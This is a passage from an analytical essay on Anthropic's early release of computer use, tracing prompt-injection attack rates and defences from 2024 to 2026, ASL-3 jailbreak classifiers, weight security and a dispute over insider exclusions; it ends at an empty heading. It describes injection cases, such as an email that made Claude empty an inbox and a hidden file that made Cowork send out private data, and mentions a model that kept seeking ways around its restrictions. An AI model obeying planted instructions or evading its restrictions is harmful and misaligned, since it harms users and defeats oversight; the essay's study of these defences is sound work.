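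OpenAI cited GPT-2, a language model it partly withheld in 2019, as an example of the older, more cautious approach. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argued that GPT-2's gradual release was already iterative deployment. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts that OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, released increasingly large versions from May, and published the full model in November, when the harms it feared had still not appeared. On Brundage's reading, a developer can deploy iteratively by starting small instead of giving everyone a feature on the first day.

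OpenAI's later experience gives this reading some support. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures in a new model that tests had missed and that appeared during limited, closely monitored internal deployment. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and monitoring, and then restored access. It presents this as evidence for iterative deployment, and it did learn something from real use that it had not learned from tests. But it learned this without a general release, which suggests that *r0* can be substantial.

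### Overhang

Supporters of early release also worry that holding abilities back could make later progress more abrupt. An "overhang" is a stock of easy improvements that nobody has made yet, so a modest effort later could suddenly make AI much more capable. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, applied this idea to AI agents in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He argued that if companies spend billions on language models and only millions on turning them into agents, agents will stay weak until the incentives grow, and then improve quickly. Developers who make the easy improvements early leave fewer for when the underlying models are more dangerous.

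Christiano guessed that if better agents sped up AI progress by one day now, they would slow it by about half a day later, though he was sympathetic to estimates anywhere from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day would be worth about twice as much once AI systems were very powerful, because researchers could then study the dangers more directly. He thought that time for policymaking would gain even more in value, since governments respond to what AI can visibly do. On his figures for research, the time gained later is worth as much as the time lost now, and Christiano was accordingly ambivalent. He tentatively guessed that improving agents was good on balance, partly because people can follow the steps an agent takes, but he advised against doing it as a way to improve safety.

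The estimate applies only to neglected areas. Christiano points out that speeding up all of AI by a day brings dangerous systems a day closer. Computer use was still fairly undeveloped in October 2024, so the overhang argument had some force then, but it weakens as companies invest more in agents.

Christiano mainly defended publishing information about what AI systems can do. He made a "wild guess" that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from speeding up progress. A company can provide much of this information by publishing evaluations and demonstrations from a restricted release, so his argument only partly supports a general release.

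### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, makes a related case for early warning in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Abilities that are very expensive when they first appear soon become cheap. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society knows what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, for example, or help power companies improve their defences against hackers. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue more generally for reducing the harm that a given ability does at a given level of use, because controlling who develops AI becomes harder as the number of developers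 grows.

Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier and by delaying the date when they become widely available. A general release may help with forecasting, since far more people see what AI can do, but it works against the delay. Toner approves of the current practice, in which companies keep the most advanced models private and openly available equivalents follow months or years later. When Anthropic released computer use, it kept the model's weights and could still block abusive customers, so part of the buffer remained. But anyone willing to open an account could immediately start looking for harmful uses.

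Toner warns that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly. She also limits her argument to misuse by people and is much less confident that society could adapt in the same way to AI systems that escape human control. Her argument therefore leaves out part of the danger from agents, which can do harm without a malicious user.

### Rivalry between developers

*A* reflects the objection that a release shows competitors what is possible and what customers will pay for. In a discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, another essay by Christiano, one participant guessed that ChatGPT alone had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. The reply was that ChatGPT had exposed a gap between what people believed language models could do and what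 the models could do, and that this gap would have closed anyway, perhaps when GPT-4 came out. If so, ChatGPT brought the race forward by a few months, and *A* is the value of those months.

The same reply fits computer use, since several rivals were already working on similar features. It is less convincing as a general defence, because each company can point to the others. Restraint may spread between companies too. When OpenAI cancelled a planned model in autumn 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, argued that Anthropic could now afford to hold back as well. Companies do pay for restraint, though. OpenAI said that its own pause that September had a competitive cost, and it called for common standards so that careful companies would not lose out, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

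### How far the lessons carry over

Stronger models may fail in ways that weaker ones do not. A model that OpenAI tested internally in 2026 often kept looking for ways around its restrictions, whereas earlier models tended to give up and return to the user. More public use of the earlier models would therefore probably not have revealed this problem.

Supporters of early release can point to lessons that depend less on the model. A confirmation step before a payment, a log of the agent's actions and a channel for reporting attacks are useful whichever model is running. Training one model to ignore a known set of malicious instructions is more likely to go out of date. But a more capable model could find a way round even a confirmation step, so developers have to retest old safeguards on each new model.

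Lessons from an early release should carry over best when the released model is only slightly weaker than the next one. A much weaker model does less harm in the meantime, but it also has less in common with the more capable models the lessons are meant for. The Decoder describes Anthropic's plan in April 2026 to test new safeguards on a less risky model before making its most capable models widely available. That plan makes sense only if the gap between those models is small.

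### Dependent customers and practised attackers

Once customers have built products on a feature, the developer can still switch it off but has strong commercial reasons not to, so adoption that looked reversible may turn out to be nearly permanent. That raises *H*, since the feature will probably stay on stronger models even if its flaws remain. In a commentary for a general audience, Gans (2024) proposes making AI adoption more reversible by reforming institutions and infrastructure. A developer could do the same on a small scale by granting access for a fixed period, or by announcing in advance which test results would lead it to withdraw the feature, but Anthropic did neither with computer use.

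Attackers also use the early period to practise. A technique they develop against a weak model may work against a strong one, in which case *C* should include the later attacks as well as the immediate ones. OpenAI lists empowering malicious actors among the drawbacks that could make it change its approach to deployment. The usual reply is that attackers will get their chance whenever a feature comes out, so defenders should face them while models are weak. That is right as long as defenders learn at least as quickly as attackers. A restricted release helps defenders by giving them time with the feature before attackers have it.

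### Weight security

Public use teaches a developer very little about protecting its weights, so *r* is close to zero for theft. Customers send requests to the company's servers and receive answers, and no amount of this will show the company whether a spy could copy the model.

Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* suggests a partial reply. It notes that debates about how well a company should guard its models depend on how much harm a leak could do, and therefore on what the models can do. Public use can improve estimates of both, which helps a company decide how much security it needs. Evaluations can do that too, and the company still has to build the security, though it can do so while releasing a feature early. The objection therefore does not defeat the case for early release, but a company cannot count lessons from users as progress towards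 the weight security that its scaling policy will demand.

### Repeating the argument at every level

A company at ASL-2 can argue that it should release a feature before models reach ASL-3, and a year later make the same argument about the next feature and ASL-4. If the reasoning applies at every level, a company can't use it to decide when to stop releasing features early.

The result of the inequality can change as models become more capable, because the harm done in the meantime grows. Suppose that in the earlier example, with *q* at 0.5, *H* doubles to 200 at the next level while *C* rises tenfold to 30. The gain is now 20 units and the loss is 35, so the release fails the test. But a company that wants to go ahead can raise its estimate of *H* or *q*, and outsiders cannot easily prove the estimate wrong. OpenAI promised to change its plans significantly if the balance of benefits and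 risks shifted, but did not explain how it would recognise the shift.

One remedy is to decide beforehand when to stop, which is the purpose of scaling policies. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano argues that even preliminary policies like Anthropic's create urgency to put protections in place, and make a pause more likely if those protections aren't ready in time. He does not consider voluntary policies a substitute for regulation.

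*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models this remedy mathematically. In the model, a company learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting, and it either bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the gain. A regulator sets a maximum scale for each date and adjusts later limits as evidence comes in. The limit constrains the company only if it wants to scale faster. If the company chooses to go more slowly, it is keeping open the option to stop if bad news arrives, and society benefits from that caution too.

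Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a limit gives society the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately knows. Under their assumptions, it is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. But the regulator needs its own evidence to set the limit. The model also assumes that nobody can scale the technology back down, which is truer of published weights than of a feature on a company's servers.

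A simpler check is to ask what the last release achieved. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, Karnofsky (2024) defends early scaling policies as rough first versions that companies should improve through use. He suggests that critics judge the policies less by their rigor than by how often companies revise them and whether companies list open questions and eventually resolve them. The same standard would suit early releases. A company that repeats the argument for early release at ASL-3 should be able to name the problems it found at ASL-2 and show which it has solved.

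## Prompt injection from 2024 to 2026: was the problem solved in time?

Anthropic's argument for releasing computer use early depended on developers being able to solve a feature's safety problems before more dangerous models have it. Prompt injection is a good test of whether they can, because Anthropic named it as a risk at the launch and has measured it repeatedly since. Anthropic released computer use in October 2024 and its first ASL-3 model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, so the deadline for solving the problem was seven months.

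### What seven months achieved

Anthropic had not solved the problem by then. Its system card for Opus 4 (the safety report published with a model) describes a test of about 600 scenarios, covering coding platforms, web browsers and everyday tasks such as managing email. Anthropic reports that Opus 4 resisted 71 per cent of the attacks unaided and 89 per cent with extra safeguards, so about one attack in nine still worked. Willison called a failure rate of around one in ten "still really bad".

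The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 resisted 74 per cent of the attacks without added safeguards, so the model that needed stronger protection was slightly easier to hijack than its predecessor. The two were equally resistant only with the added safeguards.

Anthropic had published no success rate for the October 2024 model, so outsiders cannot tell how much progress Anthropic had made since then against prompt injection. It had trained its models to recognise attacks and built detectors that could stop a model mid-task. These measures are enough for the weaker form of the argument, in which the release only had to give Anthropic a head start. They are not enough for the stronger form, but Anthropic still put computer use on Opus 4.

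Missing the deadline may have mattered less than it seems. ASL-3 protections are mainly a response to a model's knowledge of weapons, which doesn't help an attacker who uses a web page to hijack Opus 4 and steal someone's email. The damage from such an attack depends on how much access the user has given the agent and how competently the agent acts, but both were also growing.

### The Chrome pilot

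In August 2025, Anthropic began testing a browser extension that lets Claude click, type and fill in forms in a customer's own Chrome browser. This time it restricted the release to 1,000 subscribers. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports results from 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without new safeguards, 23.6 per cent of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email claimed that security rules required the user to delete messages, and Claude emptied the inbox without asking. The new safeguards stopped that attack and cut the overall success rate to 11.2 per cent. On four other attack types that exist only in browsers, such as form fields invisible to people, they cut the success rate from 35.7 per cent to zero.

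Willison (2025) argued that 11.2 per cent was "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that it could be wise to release such a product without complete protection. In Anthropic's defence, it ran the tests in a mode where Claude acts without asking permission, whereas by default the extension asked before it bought, published or shared anything.

Anthropic also considered 11.2 per cent too high for a general release and wanted to get the figure "much closer to zero" first. Yet its older computer use feature, which had been available to any developer for ten months, did worse in the same comparison. One difference is that Anthropic had told developers to run computer use on an isolated machine, whereas the extension worked inside people's logged-in accounts. Even so, Anthropic was now applying a condition for general release that it had not applied in 2024.

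### How the defences work

In the earlier price comparison example, one hotel's page contains an instruction for Claude to forward the user's email. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, published in summer 2026, describes several points at which the company's software can stop the attack.

Anthropic's defence starts with training the model on attacks placed in simulated web pages and rewarding it for recognising them and refusing to comply. Anthropic keeps a library of these attacks and adds any new one that succeeds against a current model, for use in training later models. This training always relies on attacks that somebody has already found.

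When Claude opens the hotel's page, Anthropic's detectors, called probes, scan the text before Claude acts on it. If a probe detects a possible attack, Claude receives a warning and can check with the user. Malicious text is harder for probes to detect when it resembles ordinary business writing, such as a note about a company's filing policy.

If Claude follows the instruction anyway and tries to forward the messages, a separate classifier compares that action with the user's request. Forwarding email has nothing to do with hotel prices, so the classifier blocks it. The comparison is harder when the harmful action resembles the task. Marking messages as read is a normal part of sorting email, but an attacker may want the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read.

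Permissions limit the damage from an attack whether or not anyone notices it. In the pilot, users chose which websites Claude could visit, and Anthropic blocked whole categories, including financial services. Confirmation prompts help only if people read them, and they make the agent slower and less useful. By summer 2026, Anthropic had let its classifier approve actions in place of the user, which it describes as the default in the side panel of Cowork, its agent for office work. Customers can turn this off, but those who leave it on rely on one AI model to check another, and an attacker may be able to fool both.

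A stricter design keeps untrusted text away from decisions about actions. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan to open three pages, copy three prices and compare them. A second model, which has no tools, reads the pages and returns only the prices. The hotel's page can still give a false price, but it cannot add a step to the plan. The drawback is that the whole plan must be written in advance, which is impossible for an agent that works from screenshots because it has to choose each click based on what it has just seen.

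OpenAI has moved towards the same view. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's March 2026 guidance advises developers to design systems that limit the damage from a successful attack, because the most effective attacks increasingly resemble the tricks con artists use on people.

### Anthropic's measurements

The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded in Anthropic's own tests. VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures from the model's system card, and the Mythos Preview figures come from hugobowne's digest, *Prompt Injection Robustness*. "Safeguards" are protections added around the model, such as probes and classifiers.

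| Date and model | Test | Attempts and attacker | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, Opus 4 | Computer use, about 600 scenarios | Not stated | 29% | 11% |
| August 2025, Chrome pilot | Browser, 123 cases | Not stated | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025, Opus 4.5 | Browser | Adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| February 2026, Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 1 attempt | 17.8% | |
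| February 2026, Opus 4.6 | Computer use | At least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| April 2026, Mythos Preview | Computer use | 1 attempt | 0.4% | |
| Summer 2026, Opus 4.5 | Browser, harder test | Attacks from professional testers | 17.6% | 16.7% (safeguards of November 2025) |
| Summer 2026, Opus 5 | Browser, harder test | Attacks from professional testers | 3.8% | 0% |

These rows use different measures, so they do not form a trend. The 8.0 per cent for Opus 4.5 is the share of individual attacks that worked, while the 78.6 per cent for Opus 4.6 is the chance that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds. The results depend on the task as much as on the number of attempts. Most persistent attackers succeeded against Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical desktop, but all 200 attempts failed in a coding environment. Some of the browser figures also exclude attacks that Claude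 never encountered.

The published figures for a single model, Opus 4.8, show how much depends on the test:

- below 0.08 per cent in Anthropic's test of known techniques, with safeguards
- 2.09 per cent in a coding test with an adaptive attacker and 200 attempts per scenario, according to Digital Applied (2026)
- 5.5 per cent after 15 attempts in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

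Comparisons within one test are more reliable, and they show large improvements. The success rate of single attack attempts in computer use fell from 17.8 per cent to 0.4 per cent between February and April 2026. On the harder browser test, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards about a fifth as often as against Opus 4.5. But progress was uneven. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models on its coding and computer-use safety tests.

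The results for Opus 4.5 also show how quickly a reassuring figure can go out of date. In November 2025, the new safeguards cut the attack success rate by more than four-fifths, to 1.4 per cent. Against the professional testers' attacks, the strongest safeguards from that month cut it by only about a twentieth, to 16.7 per cent. The pilot's safeguards became outdated even faster. They halved the success rate in August, but when Anthropic tested them on Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attacker three months later, they lowered it only from 8.0 to 7.6 per cent.

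The November results are encouraging for the fifth premise in the argument for early release, that solutions would still work on more dangerous models. The improved safeguards worked on all four models that Anthropic tried, cutting attack success rates from 8–14 per cent to 1.4–2.4 per cent. Defences against prompt injection seem to carry over fairly well to new models but much less well to new generations of attacks. A developer will therefore overestimate *q*, the share of its lessons that will still apply, if it bases the estimate only on trying its safeguards on a newer model.

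The 57.1 per cent figure is the most important one for computer use. A persistent attacker could still hijack the feature more often than not, even with safeguards on, more than fifteen months after its launch and almost nine months after the first ASL-3 model.

### Tests of published defences and rival models

Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities have shown why a low attack success rate can mislead. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, in which a program tries an attack, scores the result and uses the score to write a better one. They also ran a competition with more than 500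 human participants.

Most of the defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time:

- Spotlighting, which marks the text that a model should trust, let through as few as 1 per cent of the fixed attacks but more than 95 per cent of the adaptive ones.
- MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, went from 2 per cent to 96 per cent.
- Three of the four filters that scan text for attacks failed more than 90 per cent of the time, and the fourth failed 71 per cent of the time.
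- MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and checks whether it still takes the same actions. It failed 76 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent once the attacker knew how it worked.

On a subset of the scenarios, automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants as a group succeeded every time.

These attackers had advantages that a criminal might lack, including plenty of computing power and, when attacking filters, access to the filter's confidence score. The twelve defences were research projects and commercial filters, and did not include Anthropic's full set of safeguards or a design that separates planning from reading. The results therefore don't show that an attacker could break Claude's current protections as easily. But Anthropic's older figures deserve little trust as measures of security, given these results, because Anthropic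 did not say whether the attackers in its tests adapted.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a later competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models in 41 scenarios, eight of which involved computer use. An attack succeeded if it made the model do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, kept the model from revealing this in its final answer. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

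Gray Swan organised the competition with the help of AI companies, including Anthropic, whose staff are among the co-authors. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, which reduces the scope for favouritism. But they saw the conversation in advance and knew which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The competition did not test attacks that develop over several turns.

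Even a 0.5 per cent success rate gives limited protection if attackers can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance, an attacker making 200 attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since some scenarios are much harder than others, but participants' successes rose roughly in line with their attempts throughout the competition, with no sign that they were running out of ideas. Some of their strategies also worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies.

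Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. Developers therefore can't expect the problem to disappear as models become more capable. In July 2026, the independent tester veganmosfet could still get Anthropic's coding agent to run untrusted code, though less reliably than with an earlier model (*The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*).

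### Is a complete solution possible?

Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" in November 2025. A month later, OpenAI admitted that it may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. In 2026, The Decoder suggested that Anthropic might have solved it for browsers, because no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios.

These statements are compatible because a system can pass a test and still be vulnerable. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what attackers might try, a perfect score would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Attackers also look for whatever the test left out, so their attempts are not random. When Anthropic's original browser test no longer produced any successful attacks on its newest models, the company replaced it with a harder one, on which attacks succeeded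 again. With every safeguard on, the attack success rate on the harder test was zero for Opus 5 and 0.3 per cent for Fable 5. Anthropic says the successful attacks on Fable 5 all involved low-severity scenarios.

Anthropic never set a standard for solving prompt injection, so whether it has solved the problem depends on the standard applied. By summer 2026, it had probably made casual attacks on its browser product rare. But people who give an agent access to their bank or their employer's files might reasonably expect it to withstand skilled attackers who adapt, and a good score on Anthropic's own test cannot establish that it does.

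### How far the feature had spread

While success rates were falling, far more people began to use these agents. Anthropic opened the Chrome extension to all Max subscribers in November 2025, extended the beta to its other paid plans in December, and made it generally available in summer 2026. Claude Code, its coding agent, runs commands on developers' machines, and Cowork handles files and office tasks. By November 2026, Anthropic was trying out its newest models across Claude Code, Cowork and its chat service, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Rivals also had browser agents. Dziemian and colleagues cite a survey in which 62 per cent of organisations were experimenting with AI agents.

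Total harm depends on the success rate of attacks multiplied by the number that agents encounter. A tenfold drop in the rate brings no overall improvement if agents encounter ten times as many attacks. Wider use of agents also gives criminals more reason to write attacks. None of the test results above measures how often agents encounter attacks in ordinary use, because testers attack on purpose and most web pages contain no attacks.

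### What public use contributed

Anthropic has learned something from real use, since its library of attacks draws on monitoring of its products as well as on automated attackers and outside testers. When it announced the Chrome pilot, it argued that internal testing cannot reproduce the websites people visit, the requests they make or the way malicious content appears in practice.

Outsiders have also found serious weaknesses in released products. According to SuperAlign, researchers at PromptArmor hid instructions in a harmless-looking file and made Cowork send private data out through a connection that Anthropic had approved. Cowork's isolation didn't prevent this, because the approved connection led outside it. The flaw was in how the product's parts fitted together, so tests of the model alone could easily miss it. The AI company Perplexity had a similar problem with its Comet browser.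 A summary of press coverage, *Anthropic's auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*, describes an attack that made Comet start password recovery for a user's Gmail account, and suggests that Perplexity's first fix failed.

In both cases, however, researchers looking for a weakness found it. They needed access to the product, which a restricted release could have given them, as it could have given Rehberger in 2024. Professional testers also produced the attacks that exposed Opus 4.5's outdated safeguards. Finding attacks this way is cheap. Gray Swan's competition collected more than 8,000 successful attacks in three weeks for $40,000 in prizes, and a small number of skilled participants found a disproportionate share of them. For prompt injection, a few hundred motivated experts seem to find more attacks than a large number of ordinary customers would, which makes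 *r0*, the benefit of restricted testing, high.

Public use may have taught Anthropic more about customers who deliberately misuse the feature. Anthropic based some of the misuse tests in the Opus 4 system card on real cases that its monitoring had caught, but the card mentions no such source for the prompt injection tests. Widespread use should also show how often criminals try prompt injection and how often people approve dangerous actions without reading them, but Anthropic's posts about the Chrome extension give no figures for either.

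The extension's release is the closest thing to a trial of the alternative that Anthropic passed over in 2024. Anthropic began with 1,000 people, told them to avoid sensitive sites, and widened access in stages. Every paying customer could use the extension within about four months, although Anthropic waited about a year before calling it generally available. The comparison is imperfect because computer use had already been public for ten months when the pilot began, and Anthropic may have learned some of what it knew by then from that earlier release. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how many of the attacks in its library came from customers' use and how many came from people it had paid or invited to look for them.

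## Claude Opus 4 in May 2025: reaching the higher level and redefining it

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied its ASL-3 standard. In the early-release argument, ASL-3 was the point where unsolved problems become more dangerous. Anthropic had begun preparing the ASL-3 protections before it knew whether it needed them, but it had also narrowed the standard's requirements eight days before the launch.

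### Protecting a model that might not need it

Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 crossed its weapons threshold. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold to stay at ASL-2, though it had improved on some tests related to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after launching Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to give its next, most advanced model ASL-3 protection even if it had not established that the model needed it. Anthropic wanted the protections ready before its policy might require them, and it wanted to start early because it expected to have to refine them. In its announcement, Anthropic added that early activation "simplifies model releases" because evaluations take longer as models approach a threshold.

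Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the weapons tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers said it behaved unlike any model they had tried. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company's modelling suggested someone might be able to use Opus 4 to synthesise something like COVID, according to journalist Garrison Lovely's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025).

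Anthropic called the step proactive and said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. The decision after Sonnet 3.7 was voluntary, but by the launch Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, so its policy required the protections.

In October 2024, Anthropic released a feature early so that its problems would appear on a model too weak to do catastrophic harm. It used similar reasoning in May 2025 when it introduced protection early, to find the protection's problems on a model that might not need it. Both plans depend on learning from use while mistakes do little harm, but the mistakes affect different people. Releasing a feature too soon can let strangers hijack customers' computers, while introducing a safeguard too soon wastes some of Anthropic's computing power and blocks some harmless questions, and Anthropic can switch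 the safeguard off. Early protection therefore needs much less evidence to justify it than early release does.

Before the launch, Anthropic also tested the new classifiers on a small scale. It used them to protect Sonnet 3.7, invited outside testers to attack them, and paid for successful attacks. This test did not require releasing a more dangerous model to the public.

### The safeguards against weapons misuse

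The main new deployment safeguard was a set of misuse classifiers. To train them, Anthropic wrote descriptions of three kinds of use: prohibited, clearly harmless, and legitimate but close to prohibited use. It then had a model generate examples of each. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

Anthropic concentrated on stopping universal jailbreaks, which work on many questions, because it expects that an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. The classifiers are not meant to stop someone from looking up a single fact, such as the formula for the nerve agent sarin. Slower, more powerful classifiers check for attacks that the first set missed. Anthropic also pays up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak and hires firms to watch black markets for others. Customers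 with a legitimate need, such as biologists, can apply for an exemption.

None of this protects against prompt injection, which ASL-3 did not cover. But Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) added a check for new features. Before Anthropic puts an existing model into a new kind of product, its Responsible Scaling Officer has to consider whether the weapons safeguards will still work there.

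### The test results

The policy requires safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. Anthropic took this to mean that it must identify the most likely routes to a weapon and place significant obstacles along them. It acknowledged that the requirement could be read more strictly, as covering unlikely routes or demanding perfect protection, but rejected that reading as disproportionate. It published more figures for these safeguards than it had for computer use.

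In a public challenge, participants tried to get a model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got the model to answer all eight, and they took an estimated 50 hours on average. In an earlier study, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that got as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

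Anthropic points out that both groups attacked earlier classifiers. The ones it deployed were smaller, and it had tuned them to block fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to beat. It tested a version close to the final one automatically:

- It blocked every request or answer in material from an internal trial about planning a biological attack.
- It blocked 99.7 per cent of about 10,000 examples made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions.
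- It blocked 98.3 per cent of successful attacks that outsiders had found against an early version of the classifiers. The system that had survived the 3,000 hours of testing blocked 93.1 per cent.
- On two public sets of biology-related questions, it blocked 64.6 and 72.3 per cent. Anthropic had not aimed for 100 per cent, because these sets leave out the most dangerous questions.

The second and third results rely on old attacks, the same weakness as in the early tests of defences against prompt injection. The 50 hours are better evidence because people in the challenge could adapt their attacks. Anthropic also argued that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. On seven of the eight questions, successful attackers got less detail than an unguarded model gave, though on the second question they got slightly more (4.8 points against 4.4). Most of these attackers moved on once they had a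 passing answer, so the scores may understate what a determined attacker could get.

Anthropic also measured how well it could respond to new attacks. It trained a classifier on variations of older attacks and tested it on later ones, whose success rate fell from 11 to 0.53 per cent. The new classifier also wrongly blocked more harmless requests, 21.5 per cent instead of 17.9 on one set of advanced biology questions. Building it took 30 to 40 minutes, although putting a new classifier into service could take days.

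Anthropic therefore predicted that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It never made a measurable prediction like this about prompt injection. Lacking such a jailbreak on most days would seriously hinder an amateur who needs help for weeks, but an amateur who could get a usable plan in one afternoon would need it for only one day. Anthropic thought amateurs were much more likely to need weeks of help, but acknowledged that it was unsure.

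### Protecting the weights

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls to protect the model's weights. One of the more unusual ones limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights of a large model take up so much storage, a low limit gives the company time to notice a theft. In a hypothetical case, copying one terabyte would take about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second and more than 11 days at one megabyte a second. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and hoped eventually to make them low enough that a thief could hardly finish copying the weights unnoticed.

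Under another control, an employee who needs temporary access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Anthropic also allowed only approved software to run on staff computers and required more review of changes to sensitive code. It reported that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked on security or related tasks, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent range that its policy had predicted.

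Anthropic gave no test results for weight security comparable to the jailbreak figures. It mentioned hiring outside experts to attack its systems and audit its designs, but did not publish how far the attackers got. There are good reasons to keep such details secret, but without them outsiders have to rely mostly on the written standard, so a change in its wording matters more.

### The insider exclusion

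Version 2.2 of the scaling policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the range of insiders whom ASL-3 security should stop. Previously, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new version excludes all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders", whether or not a state is involved. Its list of attackers whom ASL-3 security should stop still includes "internal employees".

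Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill, as someone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. A basic insider has neither. ASL-3 therefore covers theft by employees without access to those systems, but not by those who have it or can ask for it. The two-person rule is aimed largely at sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic kept an important control on them while dropping its promise that the controls would stop them.

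Anthropic described the change as a minor revision and gave a reason for each threshold that requires ASL-3 security. In the weapons scenarios it worries about most, many people get access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. The few employees capable of stealing a model would not change that risk much. For automated AI research, the danger is an AI system sabotaging the company from within, which usually does not require anyone to steal the weights.

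The first reason is fairly strong for amateur terrorists, because a thief inside Anthropic would have to pass the model on or publish it before many of them could use it. But the likelihood of theft depends partly on security, and Anthropic's own case for its weapons safeguards relies on ASL-3 security to make theft improbable. The second reason is weaker, because a stolen model that can do a junior researcher's work would be valuable to a rival or a hostile state, even if Anthropic's analysis concentrates on sabotage.

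### Did Anthropic lower the bar to clear it?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt noticed the change the day after the launch. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025), he welcomed the new protections but objected to "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute". Nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees counted as sophisticated insiders. If the term covers everyone who can work with the weights directly, it could include much of the technical staff.

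In that case, Greenblatt argued, the exclusion also weakens protection against attackers who are still on the list. Criminal hackers often break into an employee's account and use that person's access, so a company that cannot stop its own staff may not stop the hackers either. The old standard also gave employees an easy way to check their employer's security, by asking themselves whether they could steal the model. ASL-3 security also has to protect every later model until one reaches the next threshold, and the weights may be far more tempting to steal by then.

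Greenblatt's most serious concern was compliance. Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could not rule out that Opus 4 needed it. It is hard to see why Anthropic changed the wording a week before the launch if its controls already met the old version, and if they did not, it may have been in breach of its policy for a time. Greenblatt acknowledged more innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard through temporary measures that were too expensive to keep, or it might have found gaps in a late review and covered them for a few days. He also thought that a short period of weaker security for Opus 4 was not a very big deal, and that other companies had made weaker commitments.

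The timing supports the critics but does not prove their case. A company preparing to apply a standard for the first time will naturally read it closely and find parts that seem unnecessary. Anthropic could have settled the matter by saying whether its security met the old wording on 13 May, but it did not do so in its explanation of the change or in its ASL-3 report.

### The dispute over cloud companies

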